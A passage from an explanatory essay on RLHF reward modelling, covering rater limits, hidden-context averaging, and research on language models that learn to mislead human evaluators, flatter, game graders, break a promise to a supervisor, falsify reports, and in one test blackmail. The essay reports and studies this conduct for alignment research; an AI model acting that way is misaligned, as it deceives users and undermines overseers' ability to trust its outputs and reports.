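The fundamental problems are the ones those measures cannot fix. Some tasks are too hard for people to judge. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. People can also be misled, so a policy "can exploit the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively". Budgets are also limited, so developers must trade the quality of each judgement against the number and length of the conversations judged.

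Sycophancy falls on both sides of this line. Casper and colleagues list pandering to raters' biases among the tractable problems, but also mention sycophancy when explaining how policies mislead people. The evidence divides in a similar way, since some raters missed false arguments they had no means of checking, while others simply liked flattering advice.

A fundamental limit of RLHF may not apply to other training methods. Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards, and developers have since added rubrics and programs that check outputs. Casper and colleagues also call their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "soft", because even the tractable ones can't be eliminated entirely.

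### Averaging over people who differ

Careful raters can still leave out something the reward model needs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when a choice depends on hidden context, meaning something absent from the data, such as who the rater was, what instructions they followed, or what they knew.

Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college in the United States. Its developer asks students whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of the students come from high-income families and that, with invented numbers, the two groups value two possible answers as follows:

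| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about the Pell Grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Answer about essay writing | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The answer about the grant has the higher average value. But if everyone chooses the answer they value more, the essay answer wins 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model makes its reward higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With β = 0.1, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer would end up giving the essay answer about a million times as often as the grant answer. Changing the 10 in the table to 1,000 would not change the rewards or the policy, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it.

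Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that can go against a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70% on average and receives the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

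Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60% falsely ranked B last, B's average win rate would fall to 40%, and A would receive the highest reward.

The averaging is often harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, apart from some unusual cases, the rewards rank answers by their average value if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary noise in people's judgements may meet these conditions, but the grant example does not, because opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other.

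Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no fixed method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Recording the context could help. If the prompt or the data included the student's family income, a reward model could learn different scores for the two groups.

A developer may still be able to detect the effects of context that nobody recorded. The researchers trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed. They tested these models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the data given to the models did not include which criterion each rater had used. On jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above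 the safe one 25% of the time. One of the new models did so 13% of the time when the researchers used the low end of its range as the score, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

This pessimistic scoring suits safety, where an answer that some raters strongly reject is probably bad. It would do little for the low-income students, because the majority's low ratings of the grant answer would determine its score. A developer would still have to decide how to weigh a large benefit to one group against a mild inconvenience to another.

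### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The structural view predicts that RLHF can make a policy better at persuading its judges without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One policy answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

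For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers that people approved | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
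|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. After RLHF, the policies wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even though the students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

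The question-answering results are now much weaker evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models had never seen the passages. The policy saw only the beginning of each passage, cut to about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that at least 86% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training a policy without that information can make its answers sound right without making them correct more often.

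Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy hardly improved. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they did not show whether the more accurate policy's remaining errors were more convincing.

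Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text either. That is a reasonable way to imitate hurried raters, but it doesn't explain why the policy should also go without the passage, although they pointed out that common training software shortens long inputs too.

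The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect. They don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They object that this experiment gives little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading behavior, especially when the raters are paid annotators and the policy has enough information to earn reward by being right.

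### Preferences as the wrong target

Even a well-informed rater may prefer a response that an assistant should not give. A pupil stuck on a maths problem may prefer a tutor who supplies the answer, but a good tutor gives a hint. A reward model that predicted the pupil's choices perfectly would therefore train a tutor to supply the answer.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general case that preferences represent values poorly. A preference for one option over another leaves out the reasons behind it, and some values can't be traded against each other on a single scale. A theory of how to satisfy preferences also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning an AI system with the norms appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate and agree on those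 norms.

Another argument for the same conclusion is that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The bias towards jargon may be an example, because readers want expertise and reward models learned to favour the vocabulary that usually comes with it.

A developer who chooses norms as the target still has to turn them into a training signal. Written norms against sycophancy did not prevent GPT-4o's flattery or the positive weight on sycophancy in Gemma's rankings. A model can therefore misapply a good norm, much as a rater can misjudge an answer.

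The contrast with comparisons is also less sharp than it seems. The choices OpenAI's contractors made for InstructGPT reflected the company's instructions as well as their own tastes. A developer could ask an experienced teacher which of two replies is better tutoring, and train an ordinary reward model on the answers. This would still be RLHF, but the comparisons would record a judgement about the role of tutor. The new target mainly changes who judges and what question they answer. None of the nine cases tests norms that the affected people negotiated, so whether they could reach such an agreement remains open.

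### Reward as a way of shaping the policy

The first three views assume that a reward model should represent what people value. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, challenged this assumption in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reinforcement learning uses a reward to adjust the policy's network, strengthening the internal processes that led to the rewarded action. If a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. This does not require the robot to represent the reward or want it.

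On this account, a reward is closer to a teaching schedule than to a description of good outcomes. A crude reward model could still produce a policy with good habits if those habits earned the reward during training, while an accurate one could produce the wrong habits if they happened to earn the same scores as good ones.

The goblins fit this description well, because training strengthened a habit and GPT-5.4 showed no sign of pursuing the reward itself. The language models that stayed partisan after training on balanced comparisons also fit it well.

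Turner's argument is less reassuring where optimization is strong. In best-of-n sampling, any fault in the reward model's scores directly affects the output, whatever the policy has learned. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the answers that the optimal policy favours, and these are crude if the reward is crude. In the medical rubric experiment, answer length did not depend on whether the policy represented its reward. Turner's argument matters most in situations that training did not cover, where the reward does not determine the policy's behaviour.

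The essay explicitly covers a class of algorithms that includes PPO. The writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner has also revised one argument since 2022. A language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already reason about them, and training could strengthen that reasoning.

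### What models do when they learn what a grader rewards

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, looked for this kind of reasoning in a real training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or an automatic test.

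A reward-seeking model normally behaves like one that follows its developer's intentions, because the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code, but OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would measure how far the model followed the grader's preference over the leaders'.

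The opposition between the two sources matters because, in early trials with only one source, a model that learned one party's preference often inferred that other parties shared it. The model could then have followed the grader's preference only to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models that they had trained to serve the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. The results mostly matched the models' training, except that the model trained to serve users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

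They then tested models from four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The balance between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law changed much less.

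In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. Before reading any documents, the late model broke the promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. The large change therefore came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

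These results are evidence against confidently expecting trained models to ignore their graders, but they don't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. Turner counts a model as a reward optimizer only if it would choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The promise test didn't offer that choice, because breaking the promise also finished the task. The authors' definition deliberately includes models that seek reward as a means to something else.

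A transcript in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account by Højmark and colleagues, comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4. The researchers chose the examples in the full paper for effect, so one such transcript doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

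The study also used code graders rather than a reward model trained on human comparisons. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to what earns reward in conversation. They did not test one, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a model learned from similar documents what behavior reward models score highly, and then behaved that way.

If the finding extends to RLHF, improving the reward model would not be enough. A policy that had learned to please its grader would behave better under a better grader, but its behaviour would remain uncertain when it inferred that nobody was grading. This supports Turner's distinction between what a reward encodes and what a policy learns, but makes that distinction much less reassuring.

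### Where the views part

The views agree on most of the recorded facts. They disagree about three things that further experiments could test.

One question is whether better raters would choose differently. The engineering view requires that they would wherever the raters were the source of a fault, and some evidence supports this. Annotators for one dataset slightly preferred answers that resisted a user's invalid moral claim, while voters on Chatbot Arena preferred answers that endorsed such claims. People also rejected most of the jargon that reward models accepted. The experiments on flattering advice suggest the opposite, because participants rated it highly. None of the nine cases includes a direct test, in which the same people would compare the same answers immediately and again after checking the facts and living with the advice for a few weeks.

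Better raters would not fix every case. In the grant example, both groups of students already know what they want. More careful answers to the existing questions would not remove the base model's preference for freedom or love. For length and formatting, the reward model's departure from its raters is often the larger problem.

The two views also disagree about whether corrections hold under optimization. On the engineering view, each repair should leave fewer faults for the policy to exploit. The structural view predicts that optimization will keep exposing new ones, because the comparisons never specified what developers wanted. The length penalty that lowered factual accuracy and the rubrics that produced long medical answers support the structural prediction. GPT-5's lower rate of sycophancy is the best evidence for the engineering view, although OpenAI measured it itself.

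Tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish the engineering view from the structural one. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that a common kind of correction, which estimates a feature's effect and subtracts it, removes that effect from the test answers by construction if the estimate came from those same answers, so it is certain to pass. A more informative experiment would apply several corrections in turn, train a policy after each, and count the new faults each time. The count should fall if the engineering view is right and stay roughly level if the structural view is right.

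The views also differ on whether policies generalize beyond the reward. If policies learn sensible habits from a flawed reward, shallow reward models matter less. In one experiment, policies acquired only about a fifth of a bias researchers had planted in the reward model. Anthropic also reports that changes to its training stopped newer Claude models from blackmailing in a test where an earlier model often did. But the goblins spread to conversations where the reward for them did not apply, and the feeding robot followed its learned reward past the person's mouth. The o3 results also raise a problem for measuring generalization, because a model that looks for signs of a grader may treat the test itself as one.
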